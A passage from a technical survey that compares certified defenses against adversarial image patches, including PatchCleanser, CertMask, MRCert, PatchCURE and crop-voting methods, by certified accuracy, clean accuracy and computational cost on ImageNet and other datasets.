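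With four masks, the certificate takes ten passes. This is less than a third of the computation needed to vote over all 224 crops, and certified accuracy is still higher. Double-masking can therefore use less computation than voting when a defense is evaluated on clean test images.

But the certificate fails if one of the masked predictions is wrong, which is a problem when a small part of the image determines the class. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs. Error rates were about 3% with masks near the border but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre, because speed limit signs look alike once the digits are hidden. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the defense certified only 4.8% of images. Training on images covered by pairs of the defense's masks raised this to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 93.7%. This training adds no forward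 passes at prediction time. The result comes from one training run and 2,000 test images.

PatchCleanser also has to assume a patch size before it predicts, because its masks depend on that size. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this requirement impractical. Crop voting needs the patch size only for the certificate, so the same set of votes can be used to check certification for every size.

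The masks can also cover other shapes. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal combine masks for six shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all these rectangles. Column crops can't provide this guarantee, because a patch two pixels high and 224 pixels wide covers less than 1% of the image but touches every crop.

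### One round of masking and CertMask

A single round of masks is enough to detect a patch when the model assigns the clean image the same class unmasked and under each mask. If a patch changes the unmasked prediction, the model still predicts the original class under the mask that hides the patch, so the predictions disagree and the defense can issue a warning.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) measures how the running time of a detection defense depends on the number of masks. Cutting the number of masks from 36 to 4 reduced the time per image from 155 to 20 milliseconds and hardly changed the share of certified images. False alarms became noticeably more frequent, by about 5%, only with the smallest set.

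However, as Zhou and colleagues note, detection doesn't reveal the correct class. Suppose the model predicts class A when a mask covers the top left corner and class B otherwise. The image may show A, with a patch in the top left corner that changes the prediction to B whenever it is visible. Or it may show B, with a patch in the bottom right corner that changes the prediction to A only when a mask covers the top left corner. The single-mask predictions are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can always find the correct class. PatchCleanser uses its second round to distinguish the two cases.

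In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim to recover the class with one round of masking. Their masks cover every patch position at least k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if no class does. The idea is that the k masks over the patch all give the correct class, while the attacker controls the other predictions.

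The proofs don't support this rule, because they show how many masks it takes to cover every position k times, but not that the returned class stays the same under attack. For example, the model may predict class A under six masks that hide the patch completely. If it also predicts A under a seventh mask that hides most of the patch, A appears seven times and the rule no longer selects it. CertMask then returns the majority class, which can be whatever class the attacker chose.

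For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for CertMask, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The CertMask figure may measure detection. It is close to 74.3%, the best result that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal obtained on a similar ViT with Minority Reports, an earlier detection defense. CertMask's certified accuracy also falls as k rises, from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6 for patches covering 3% of the image. This drop is expected if an image counts as certified when every prediction made with a single mask is correct, since each additional mask can only make that harder.

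CertMask doesn't seem to save computation either. Lyu and colleagues argue that its cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square. But CertMask uses many more masks. For 32-pixel patches, the masks are 48 pixels wide, and the paper's formula gives

⌈3 × 224/(48 − 32)⌉ × ⌈2 × 224/(48 − 32)⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

Each mask takes one pass, so a prediction needs 1,176 passes, more than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666. Even with k = 1, the formula gives 196 masks. Lyu and colleagues report no measured running times.

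### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its correct class. Developers can calculate certified accuracy on a test set before they deploy the defense, but they can't certify a new photograph because they don't know its class or whether someone has already put a patch in it.

The check could use the network's prediction on the unmasked photograph in place of the correct class and require all 666 masked predictions to match it. *MRCert* proves that this check can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified image. The patch has changed the unmasked prediction from A to B, but the prediction is still A when a mask hides the patch, so the two disagree. PatchCleanser returns A in this case but can't certify it.

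Crop voting can certify such photographs because it requires only a lead of more than 2Δ on the incoming image. If the lead on the clean image was more than 4Δ, no patch can reduce it to 2Δ or less.

MRCert, which comes from the same research group as CrossCert, extends masking to such photographs by using more masks at once. To certify a photograph that may already contain one patch, it has to consider what a second patch could do, since the clean image is itself one patch away from the photograph. The defense distinguishes two main cases:

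- If every pair of masks gives the same class as the unmasked photograph, MRCert returns that class. It issues a certificate if all combinations of three masks also agree.
- Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that prediction. It issues a certificate if the prediction also survives any three further masks.

If a photograph fits neither case, MRCert tries again to recover the class but issues no certificate. When a clean image keeps its class under every combination of four masks, MRCert gives the image and every version of it with one patch the same class and a certificate. These images are labeled "certified even after an attack" in the table, which gives ImageNet results for MRCert, the voting half of CrossCert, and PatchCURE, which applies double-masking to internal features.

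| Patch side | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | CrossCert's vote | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | CrossCert's vote | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

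MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking, about ten points above voting. But the stricter test removes much of its advantage in certified accuracy, and at 32 pixels it certifies slightly fewer clean images than voting. Its lead in the last column also shrinks, from 8.2 to 3.5 points.

*MRCert* also tests the masking defenses on 500 images with patches from a real attack. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert correctly classified and certified 35.1% of the images on which the attack had fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none. With 32-pixel patches, the attack fooled the undefended network on every image, and MRCert certified 24.8%. PatchCURE classified 62.2% of these images correctly, compared with 49.0% for MRCert, but without a certificate. MRCert's additional masks are therefore a disadvantage if an application needs only the best guess.

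They also add a lot of computation. With 36 masks, there are 7,806 combinations of up to three masks and 66,711 of up to four. PatchCleanser needs the combinations of up to four to certify a clean image against two patches, because it has to hide both patches in each of its two rounds.

### Certification time

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on one RTX 3090, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is too little time for 66,711 full passes per image. MRCert's code builds on PatchCURE's, so it probably reruns only part of the network for each combination, and it can stop testing an image as soon as a prediction disagrees.

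The paper compares this with 41 hours for CrossCert and 38 to 40 hours (about 2.7 to 2.9 seconds per image) for PatchCleanser. These times come from different hardware, so they don't show that MRCert is faster.

PatchCleanser's certification time is also a poor guide to how long a user waits for an answer. The 666 passes are needed only for labelled test images, while a new photograph usually takes 36. MRCert is meant to certify photographs as they arrive, so its additional tests lengthen the wait whenever a user wants a certificate.

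Crop voting needs no additional tests. At the speeds Salman and colleagues measured on an A100, voting over all 19-pixel crops would classify and certify the whole validation set in about 26 minutes. Running ViT-Base 666 times per image on the same GPU would take 8.6 hours, and the resulting certificates would still cover only clean images.

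## Can a single pass replace the separate crops?

PatchCleanser runs the whole network once for each mask. PatchCURE, a defense by Xiang and colleagues, splits the network so that most of it runs only once. The first part processes the full image but keeps its regions separate, so a patch can corrupt only some of the resulting features. The second part combines the regions and runs several times, each time with different features masked. If the second part is small enough, the defense takes about as long as one plain pass. The fastest version classifies 189.9 images per second, compared with 191.7 for an undefended ViT-Base on the same GPU. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 78.3% and its certified accuracy is 44.2% against 32-pixel patches.

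### Attention within small groups

In the first k of ViT-Base's 12 layers, PatchCURE divides the 14 by 14 grid of tokens into groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. Xiang and colleagues tested groups of one column, two neighbouring columns and 2 by 2 squares. The groups are the same in all k layers, so a token's vector after these layers, called a feature, depends only on the pixels of its own group. These pixels form a strip 16 or 32 pixels wide, or a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the groups shifted from layer to layer, the influence of a patch would spread to neighbouring groups with every shift.

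ECViT also limits attention to bands, but it shifts the bands one pixel at a time and needs a pass for each shift. PatchCURE divides the image into bands only once, along the token grid, so it needs only one pass.

Local attention compares fewer pairs of tokens. In an ordinary layer, each of the 196 tokens attends to all 196, which makes 38,416 pairs. With 14 groups of 14 tokens, there are 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 pairs, or 14 times fewer. But the total computation hardly changes, because the linear layers still process every token and account for about 96% of it.

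The remaining saving of nearly 4% disappears too, because each group needs its own class token. Groups of 14 by 1 add 14 class tokens, so the layers process 210 tokens instead of 197. Xiang and colleagues estimate that this takes 18.1 billion operations, compared with 17.6 billion for an undefended ViT-Base. Groups of 2 by 2 need 49 class tokens, which brings the total to 245 tokens and the estimate to 21.1 billion operations. For groups of 14 by 2, the estimate is 17.6 billion, the same as for the undefended model.

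### From the patch to the corrupted features

The number of groups that a patch can corrupt is counted the same way as for crops. If the groups are r pixels wide and start r pixels apart, a patch m pixels wide touches at most ⌈(m + r − 1)/r⌉ of them in a row. For a 32-pixel patch and groups of 14 by 1, this is ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 groups, or three token columns. For groups of 14 by 2, it is ⌈63/32⌉ = 2 groups, or four token columns. With 2 by 2 groups, the patch can touch two groups in each direction, for a total of four groups, or 16 tokens.

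PatchCURE then applies double-masking to the features. Each mask hides as many neighbouring groups as the patch can corrupt, and by default there is a mask for every position. The table gives the resulting counts for a 32-pixel patch, with all single masks and all pairs included in the last column.

| Group size in tokens | Share of features one mask hides | Masks | Runs of the later layers for a certificate |
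|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 1 | 21% | 12 | 78 |
| 14 by 2 | 29% | 6 | 21 |
| 2 by 2 | 8% | 36 | 666 |

The proof that this is safe has two steps, and the first limits how much of the feature map a patch can change. A group that the patch doesn't touch receives the same pixels and produces the same features. The feature map of the patched image therefore differs from the clean one only in a block of neighbouring groups, and the count above limits the size of that block. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can set the features in the block to anything. A real attacker has less freedom, because some combinations of features don't correspond to any pattern of pixels, so a guarantee against the assumed attacker also holds against a real one.

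The second step goes from the features to the prediction. The later layers classify a feature map instead of an image, so the double-masking proof applies to them unchanged. If they predict the correct class for the clean features under every mask and every pair of masks, PatchCURE returns that class however a patch of the stated size alters the image.

The masks have to remove everything that depends on the corrupted block, including the class tokens of its groups. If the later layers received those class tokens unmasked, the patch could influence every prediction.

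### Choosing where to split the network

With k = 12, all layers use local attention, so each run only has to average the unmasked features and apply the final linear map. This takes fewer than a million multiplications for 1,000 classes. The 666 runs for a certificate with 2 by 2 groups add about 3% to the computation of one plain pass, whereas PatchCleanser needs 666 full passes.

With k = 0, no layer uses local attention, and PatchCURE becomes an ordinary masking defense that runs the whole network for every mask. The group size then determines only the shape of the masks. Groups of 2 by 2 give 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, almost the same set as PatchCleanser's.

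For values of k in between, the first k layers run once and the other 12 − k run once for each mask. Xiang and colleagues measured speed on one RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, using batches of four clean images and including data-loading time. The table shows their ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches. The last column is the speed of the undefended network divided by that of the defense.

| Groups | k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Time in plain passes |
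|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (undefended) | – | 83.7% | none | 191.7 | 1 |
| 14 by 2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 1.0 |
| 14 by 1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 by 2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | 1.2 |
| 14 by 2 | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 by 2 | 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 | 2.5 |
| 14 by 2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 3.3 |
| 14 by 2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 5.6 |
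| 14 by 2 | 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 | 8.0 |
| 14 by 2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 9.7 |
| 14 by 1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 | 23 |
| 2 by 2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 96 |

For groups of 14 by 2, the measured times closely fit

k/12 + 10 × (12 − k)/12

plain passes, as if the later layers ran ten times per image. There are only six masks, but double-masking needs further runs when their predictions disagree. The estimated operation counts suggest about eight runs on average. The rest of the time is probably overhead from processing small batches.

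By this formula, each layer moved from the first part to the second adds 0.75 plain passes. Moving one layer (k = 11) raises certified accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.8, but reduces speed by 43%. Going from k = 6 to k = 0 raises certified accuracy by only 0.3 points and clean accuracy by 0.4, and takes four more plain passes.

A smaller k mainly improves clean accuracy. Certified accuracy with 14 by 2 groups stops rising at 47.8%, because a pair of masks can still hide eight of the 14 token columns. With 14 by 1 groups at k = 12, certified accuracy is 47.1% and the model runs about nine times as fast as with 14 by 2 groups at k = 0, but clean accuracy is almost six points lower.

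Small squares help only if the split comes early. At k = 0, they certify 61.6% of images, far more than either kind of column, because their masks hide so little. But at k = 12 they do no better than single columns, presumably because each feature depends on too small a part of the image.

### Comparison with a vote over strips

A vote over 14 strips, one for each token column, would take about as much computation as PatchCURE with 14 by 1 groups and k = 12, because in both cases the network processes each column separately. PatchCURE then averages the features of all unmasked columns and predicts a class from the average, whereas the vote counts one predicted class from each strip.

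PatchCURE's 76.3% clean and 47.1% certified accuracy are both more than five points above ViP's results with all 224 crops and 60 epochs of training. ViP needs about 34 times the computation of a plain pass. The comparison is fairly even, since both use a ViT-Base pretrained as a masked autoencoder. Averaging features probably helps because voting gives every strip equal weight, however weakly it indicates a class. A strip of sky, for instance, gets a full vote but may contribute little to an average. As with PatchCleanser, however, the defender must know the patch size in advance.

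### The gain over earlier fast defenses

Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCURE has an advantage of 16 to 23 percentage points over earlier defenses of similar speed. They compare it with PatchGuard, which has 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. The three PatchCURE versions with k = 12 exceed PatchGuard's clean accuracy by 16.7 to 23.7 points and its certified accuracy by 18.2 to 21.1 points.

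Part of this gain comes from the network. The original PatchGuard used an older convolutional network, so Xiang and colleagues also ran its method on their own transformers:

| Groups | Clean accuracy, PatchGuard | Clean accuracy, PatchCURE | Certified accuracy, PatchGuard | Certified accuracy, PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 2 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| 14 by 1 | 75.2% | 76.3% | 29.9% | 47.1% |
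| 2 by 2 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 33.0% | 46.8% |

When both methods use the same network, PatchCURE's lead in clean accuracy shrinks to between one and two points, so almost all the gain in clean accuracy comes from the transformer and its training. The lead in certified accuracy remains between 14 and 21 points, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from double-masking.

PatchCURE also works with BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 whose smaller convolutions limit its receptive field. With receptive fields of 33 by 33 pixels and all layers in the first part, it reaches 70.8% clean accuracy and certifies about 42% or 44% of images (the paper's tables disagree). It classifies 136.8 images per second, less than half the 295.5 of an undefended ResNet-50. BagNet's smaller steps between positions produce a larger feature map, which takes more computation. A transformer avoids this problem because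 local attention leaves the number of image tokens unchanged.

For applications that only need a warning, PatchCURE can use a single round of masks, as in Minority Reports. With 14 by 2 groups and k = 12, it certifies 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. It gives the correct class without a warning on the same share of clean images, because certification and a correct answer without a warning both require every masked prediction to be correct. Groups of 2 by 2 have the lowest share, 59.5%, because their smaller masks help less when the defense never combines two of them.

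### What the single pass gives up

Local attention reduces accuracy even without double-masking. The networks with 14 by 2, 14 by 1 and 2 by 2 groups reach 79.4%, 77.4% and 72.7%, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary ViT-Base. Double-masking lowers accuracy by little more than one further percentage point.

The masks also have to cover everything that the patch can corrupt. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the image, but with 14 by 2 groups, one mask hides 29% of the features. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, PatchCURE with 14 by 2 groups and k = 6 has a clean accuracy of 95.7% but certifies only 33.8% of images. On CIFAR-10, with patches that also cover 2% of the image, it certifies 70.3%. In SVHN images, as with speed limit signs, a pair of masks can hide the digit that determines the class.

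A 32-pixel patch suits the group sizes well. A 39-pixel patch, which covers 3% of the image, can touch three groups of 14 by 2 instead of two. Two masks can then hide six of the seven groups, leaving the later layers only one strip from which to recognise the object. Xiang and colleagues found that the version with 14 by 2 groups is the most sensitive to larger patches, while the one with 2 by 2 groups is less affected. A smaller patch may not help, because by the formula a 23-pixel patch corrupts as many groups as a 32-pixel one for all three group sizes, so the same masks are needed.

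PatchCURE also needs its own training. Xiang and colleagues start from a masked autoencoder and train the network with the chosen groups, hiding random features at the split. In their experiments, each combination of group size and k is a separate network, so a developer can't simply change k after deployment to get more speed.

Saxena and colleagues show that training with masks can greatly affect accuracy. On their traffic signs, adding PatchCleanser to an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 lowered accuracy under a real attack from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misclassified the masked signs. After training with masks, accuracy under attack rose to 85.7%. Their masks cover pixels rather than features, but the later layers of PatchCURE have the same difficulty with masked input.

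A larger network can recover some of the lost accuracy. ViT-Large with 14 by 2 groups in all 24 layers reaches 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. ViT-Base with k = 9 runs at almost the same speed and is slightly less accurate on both measures, but it needs less than half the GPU memory (516 megabytes instead of 1,203).

Two networks with equal throughput can still take different amounts of time to process a single image. Xiang and colleagues list a latency of 10.3 milliseconds for the fastest version and 7.5 for the undefended network. But the two networks' throughput differs by only 2% for batches of one image, so the latency gap may partly come from how the researchers measured it. Xiang and colleagues didn't test the small processors used in cameras or cars.

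### Work since PatchCURE

Little research seems to build directly on PatchCURE. *MRCert* reuses PatchCURE's transformer to certify photographs that may already carry a patch, but describes the PatchCURE code as tightly coupled to its customized transformer and BagNet. Adapting PatchCURE to another architecture would therefore take new code as well as new training.

*MRCert* measured PatchCURE's certified accuracy at 53.4% against 32-pixel patches and about ten points higher against 16-pixel ones. The network it tested probably used 14 by 1 groups, because with the other two group sizes both patch sizes corrupt the same number of groups and should give the same result. The 53.4% is also close to the 53.8% that Xiang and colleagues report for 14 by 1 groups with k = 0. The network therefore seems to have an early split, so the result doesn't confirm the accuracy of the fast versions.

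Group size also limits protection against two patches. As with PatchCleanser, certifying an image against two patches requires the right class under every combination of four masks. With 2 by 2 groups and k = 12, PatchCURE certifies 34.9% of images against two 32-pixel patches. It still classifies 164.6 images per second, because the additional runs involve only the final linear map. *MRCert* reports that PatchCURE certified no images against two patches of 48 pixels or more. This would be expected with 14 by 1 groups, because a 48-pixel patch can corrupt four columns, and four masks of that width can hide all 14.

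Most other recent papers either mask the image itself or return to voting. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for images with several labels, uses PatchCleanser's double-masking and calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with a single label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* aims to guarantee that the correct class stays among the few highest-ranked, and notes that masking defenses are hard to extend to such guarantees.

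Lyu and colleagues object to small receptive fields in general, because they lower clean accuracy and tie a defense to particular architectures, but they don't test PatchCURE. The objection about accuracy is weaker for PatchCURE's transformer, whose fastest version loses only 5.4 points of clean accuracy compared with an undefended ViT-Base. The objection about architectures still applies when k is greater than zero, because PatchCURE then has to change how the classifier's first layers process the image.

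## How far are these defenses from the speed of an ordinary transformer?

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs at practically the same speed as an undefended ViT-Base. In published measurements, crop voting takes about 3 to 240 times as long as a plain pass. Most of this variation comes from how many crops the researchers used and how they ran the network, not from differences between the voting defenses.

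### The published times on one scale

Salman et al. and Chen et al. report the time in seconds for 1,024 images, while Xiang et al. report images per second. The table shows each defense's time divided by that of an undefended ViT-Base on the same hardware.

| Defense | Crop width | Stride | GPU | What the timing covers | Time in plain passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT | 19 pixels | 1 | A100 | network only, 1,024 images | 33 |
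| Smoothed ViT | 19 pixels | 10 | A100 | network only, 1,024 images | 3.3 |
| Smoothed ViT | 37 pixels | 1 | A100 | network only, 1,024 images | 62 |
| Smoothed ViT | 37 pixels | 10 | A100 | network only, 1,024 images | 6.2 |
| ECViT-B | 19 pixels | 1 | probably V100 | preprocessing and network, 1,024 images | about 27 |
| ECViT-B | 37 pixels | 1 | probably V100 | preprocessing and network, 1,024 images | about 66 |
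| Smoothed ViT | 37 pixels | 1 | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | about 240 |
| Smoothed ViT | 19 pixels | 10 | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | 9.4 |
| ECViT-B | 37 pixels | 1 | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | 85 |
| ViP | 37 pixels | 1 | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | about 240 |
| ViP | 37 pixels | 10 | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | 25 |
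| PatchCURE, fastest version | – | – | RTX A4000 | loading and network, batches of 4 | 1.0 |

The two ECViT ratios in the middle are estimates, because Chen and colleagues give no time for an undefended ViT-Base. The estimates assume 0.61 seconds per pass, the average for the paper's own ViT-Base baseline. If making the masked copies took up much of that time, a plain pass would be faster and the ratios higher. But that average spreads the time to load each image over many passes, whereas a plain pass would include all of it, which would lower the ratios. The only GPUs the paper names are the V100s used for training.

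In their tables, Xiang and colleagues label the voting defenses "robust" or "efficient" instead of giving crop widths and strides, but readers can identify most of the settings from the accuracies. For example, the efficient ViP has 75.3% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy, the same figures Li and colleagues report for 37-pixel crops and a stride of 10.

The efficient Smoothed ViT has 67.3% clean and 33.0% certified accuracy, which matches no setting that Salman and colleagues list. But its operation count, which Xiang and colleagues put at 63.3 billion per image, is almost exactly what 23 crops of 19 pixels need at a stride of 10. Salman and colleagues report 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy for that setting, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

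The operation count is also evidence that the strided crops wrap around the edge of the image, since the total would be only about 61 billion if the edge cut off the last two crops. Xiang and colleagues used Smoothed ViT's released code, so Smoothed ViT's strided crops probably wrap. Its certified accuracy would then be the corrected 31.4% instead of 36.9%.

### "2 to 5 times slower" and "more than 10 times"

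Salman and colleagues conclude that Smoothed ViT is only 2 to 5 times slower than an ordinary ResNet. Xiang and colleagues write that Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP all need more than 10 times the computation of an ordinary vision transformer.

The first claim compares the defense at a stride of 10 with ResNet-50, which takes 0.67 seconds for 1,024 images. With the defense, ViT-Small takes 1.4 seconds, 2.1 times as long as ResNet-50, and ViT-Base takes 3.15 seconds, 4.7 times as long. Without the defense, these two transformers take 0.4 and 0.95 seconds, so the defense makes each about 3.5 times slower.

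The second claim is correct for a vote over all crops. For 23 crops, it is wrong by the paper's own operation counts, since 63.3 billion operations is only 3.6 times the 17.6 billion of an undefended ViT-Base. The two papers therefore agree on computation at this stride, but not on running time. The next table gives Xiang and colleagues' measurements of latency (the time for a single image) and computation relative to the undefended network.

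| Defense | Images per second | Time per image in batches of 4 | Latency | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT, 37 pixels, stride 1 | 0.8 | 240 × | 210 × | 52 × |
| Smoothed ViT, 19 pixels, stride 10 | 20.5 | 9.4 × | 24 × | 3.6 × |
| ECViT-B, 37 pixels, stride 1 | 2.25 | 85 × | 213 × | 52 × |
| ViP, 37 pixels, stride 1 | 0.8 | 240 × | 218 × | 224 × |
| ViP, 37 pixels, stride 10 | 7.7 | 25 × | 23 × | 23 × |
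| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 2.1 | 91 × | 61 × | 68 × |
| PatchCleanser, most efficient version | 12.5 | 15 × | 11 × | 12 × |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 189.9 | 1.0 × | 1.4 × | 1.0 × |

### Why a narrow crop took as long as a whole image

The GPU seems to have processed the crops one after another. Smoothed ViT took 177.3 milliseconds per image with 23 crops, or 7.7 milliseconds per crop. With all 224 crops, it took 7.0 milliseconds per crop. A plain pass over a full image takes 7.5 milliseconds, so dropping most of the tokens saved almost no time per crop.

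A pass consists of many small operations, and each takes time to start, however little data it processes. With a single crop, this startup time probably accounts for most of the pass's running time. The memory use also suggests this. Xiang and colleagues note that processing masked images one by one takes less memory than processing them in a batch, and Smoothed ViT used slightly less memory than the undefended network.

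Batches of four images help only partly, because four 19-pixel crops have about 120 tokens in total, still fewer than one full image. Salman and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, enough to keep the GPU busy even with narrow crops. Their ratios therefore mostly reflect the amount of computation, while those measured on the A4000 depend heavily on the number of separate calls to the network.

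Putting the crops of one image into the same batch could avoid most of this delay. At the speed of the undefended network in batches of four, 3.6 plain passes take about 19 milliseconds, or 2.5 times the latency of a plain pass. All 224 crops of 19 pixels would take roughly 180 milliseconds, about as long as the 23 crops took one at a time. These estimates are based on the operation counts and leave out the time for making the crops.

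The full vote of Smoothed ViT ran at 0.8 images per second, the same speed as ViP, although it needs less than a quarter of the computation. The speed was still 0.8 with batches of 32 images. Running 224 plain passes per image would give 0.86 images per second, so the network probably still processed the masked tokens during this measurement. The operation count of 52 plain passes assumes that it drops them. If it did process them, the ratio of 240 is a poor guide to how fast Smoothed ViT can be.

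The ViP figures also come from an implementation that keeps the masked tokens. Li and colleagues drop these tokens, but their code wasn't public, so Xiang and colleagues wrote their own implementation. Its operation counts equal those of 224 and 23 full passes. With token dropping, the version with 23 crops would need the equivalent of about 5.4 full passes.

ECViT's code wasn't public either. The re-implemented ECViT has the same operation count as Smoothed ViT and nearly the same latency, again about 7 milliseconds for each of 224 crops. It therefore doesn't seem to group the crops as ECViT is meant to. Grouping would reduce the number of calls to 37 and should help most with small batches, so the measurement leaves out ECViT's main advantage.

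### Why seconds from different papers are not comparable

An undefended ViT-Base classifies about 1,080 images per second on the A100 used by Salman and colleagues and 192 on the A4000 used by Xiang and colleagues, a factor of 5.6. Smoothed ViT with all 37-pixel crops classifies 17.4 images per second on the A100 and 0.8 on the A4000, a factor of about 22. The difference in GPUs therefore explains only part of the gap between the two Smoothed ViT speeds, and the rest comes from how the researchers ran the defense.

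Comparing seconds can also rank two defenses wrongly. With 37-pixel crops, ECViT-B takes 40.5 seconds for 1,024 images and Smoothed ViT takes 58.7, so ECViT-B looks almost a third faster. Measured in plain passes, the two are about equal, with ECViT-B at 66 and Smoothed ViT at 62.

Including data loading in the timing makes a defense look relatively faster. On the A100, a plain pass takes 0.9 milliseconds per image and Smoothed ViT with a stride of 10 takes 3.1. If loading added 2 milliseconds to both, the slowdown would fall from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7. A user would notice only the smaller slowdown, but the GPU would still do more than three times the work.

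Slow image loading doesn't explain why PatchCURE keeps up with the undefended ViT-Base. If the GPU had to wait for images, the wait could also hide all the extra time a defense takes. But ResNet-50 processed 295.5 images per second on the same system, so images could be loaded much faster than the 192 per second that ViT-Base processed.

The 1% difference in speed between PatchCURE and ViT-Base is too small to mean much, because reported speeds for the same defense can differ by more than that. Xiang and colleagues list PatchGuard at 177.4 images per second in one table and 162.9 in another.

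Salman and colleagues apparently calculated the strided times from the time for the full vote. The ratios between the times are exact, and the listed uncertainties also shrink as the stride grows, from 0.17 seconds for all 19-pixel crops to 0.02 seconds at a stride of 10. The calculation slightly understates the time needed to run 23 crops, so a ratio of about 3.5 is more realistic than 3.3 for large batches.

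### Which defense certifies the most images for the same cost

Operation counts are the fairest basis for comparing the defenses, because measured times depend heavily on the implementation. The next table shows the strongest ImageNet results against 32-pixel patches at several levels of computation. The operation counts for PatchCleanser and PatchCURE with ViT-Base come from Xiang and colleagues. Those for ViP and for PatchCURE with ViT-Large are calculated from the number of tokens and the size of the network.

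| Cost in plain passes of ViT-Base | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | PatchCURE, groups of 14 by 1, k = 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| 2.8 | PatchCURE, groups of 14 by 2, k = 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| 3.5 | ViP, 23 crops, 60 epochs | 69.9% | 39.8% |
| 3.6 | PatchCURE, ViT-Large, groups of 14 by 2 | 80.3% | 47.7% |
| 12 | ViP, ViT-Large, 23 crops | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| 12 | PatchCleanser, most efficient version | 82.0% | 55.1% |
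| 24 | ViP, ViT-Large, 45 crops | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| 34 | ViP, 224 crops, 60 epochs | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| 68 | PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% |

PatchCURE can run in about one plain pass, and no voting defense in the published results is that fast. At about three passes, PatchCURE with ViT-Large certifies eight percentage points more images than ViP. Using three passes instead of one hardly raises PatchCURE's certified accuracy, but it adds four points of clean accuracy.

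At around ten passes, the efficient version of PatchCleanser is about ten points ahead of the best vote, but it needs slightly more than ten passes, and its measured time is 15 times that of the undefended network. Under a strict time limit of ten plain passes, the best measured option is PatchCURE with 14 by 2 groups and k = 0, which certifies 47.8% and takes 9.7 times as long as the undefended network. At a limit of 30 passes, the efficient PatchCleanser is still ahead, although it uses less than half of that limit.

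PatchCleanser's most robust version takes an average of about 68 plain passes per prediction. It takes 36 when all masks agree, but some images require a second round. The average is about twice the computation of a vote over all 19-pixel crops, and a certificate requires additional passes.

Correcting for crops that wrap around the image edge would widen the gap further. ViP, with 23 crops and 60 epochs of training, would then certify 34.2% of images instead of 39.8%.

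### An exception on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, crop voting needs much less computation for its certified accuracy than the published speeds suggest. Xiang and colleagues list 0.7 images per second for Smoothed ViT and 2.3 for ECViT, nearly the same as on ImageNet. These speeds seem to be based on 224 crops per image, since the network receives CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. But the certified accuracies come from voting over the original 32 pixel columns, which takes only 32 crops.

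After enlargement, each 4-pixel crop is 28 pixels wide and successive crops start 7 pixels apart. With token dropping, the vote takes about as much computation as (28 + 16 − 1)/7 ≈ 6 ordinary forward passes. With that much computation, ECViT-B certifies 76.4% of images and has 93.5% clean accuracy. PatchCURE with 14 by 2 groups and k = 6 takes 4.2 times as long as the undefended network, certifies 70.3% of images and has 96.8% clean accuracy.

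ECViT's 4-pixel patches become 28 pixels wide, slightly smaller than PatchCURE's 32, but this doesn't explain ECViT's lead. A patch of either size can corrupt two of PatchCURE's groups and requires the same masks. With 2 by 2 groups and k = 3, PatchCURE certifies 80.5%, more than ECViT, but takes 38 times as long as the undefended network. PatchCleanser certifies 86.5% and takes about 50 times as long as that network.

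### Newer hardware and larger transformers

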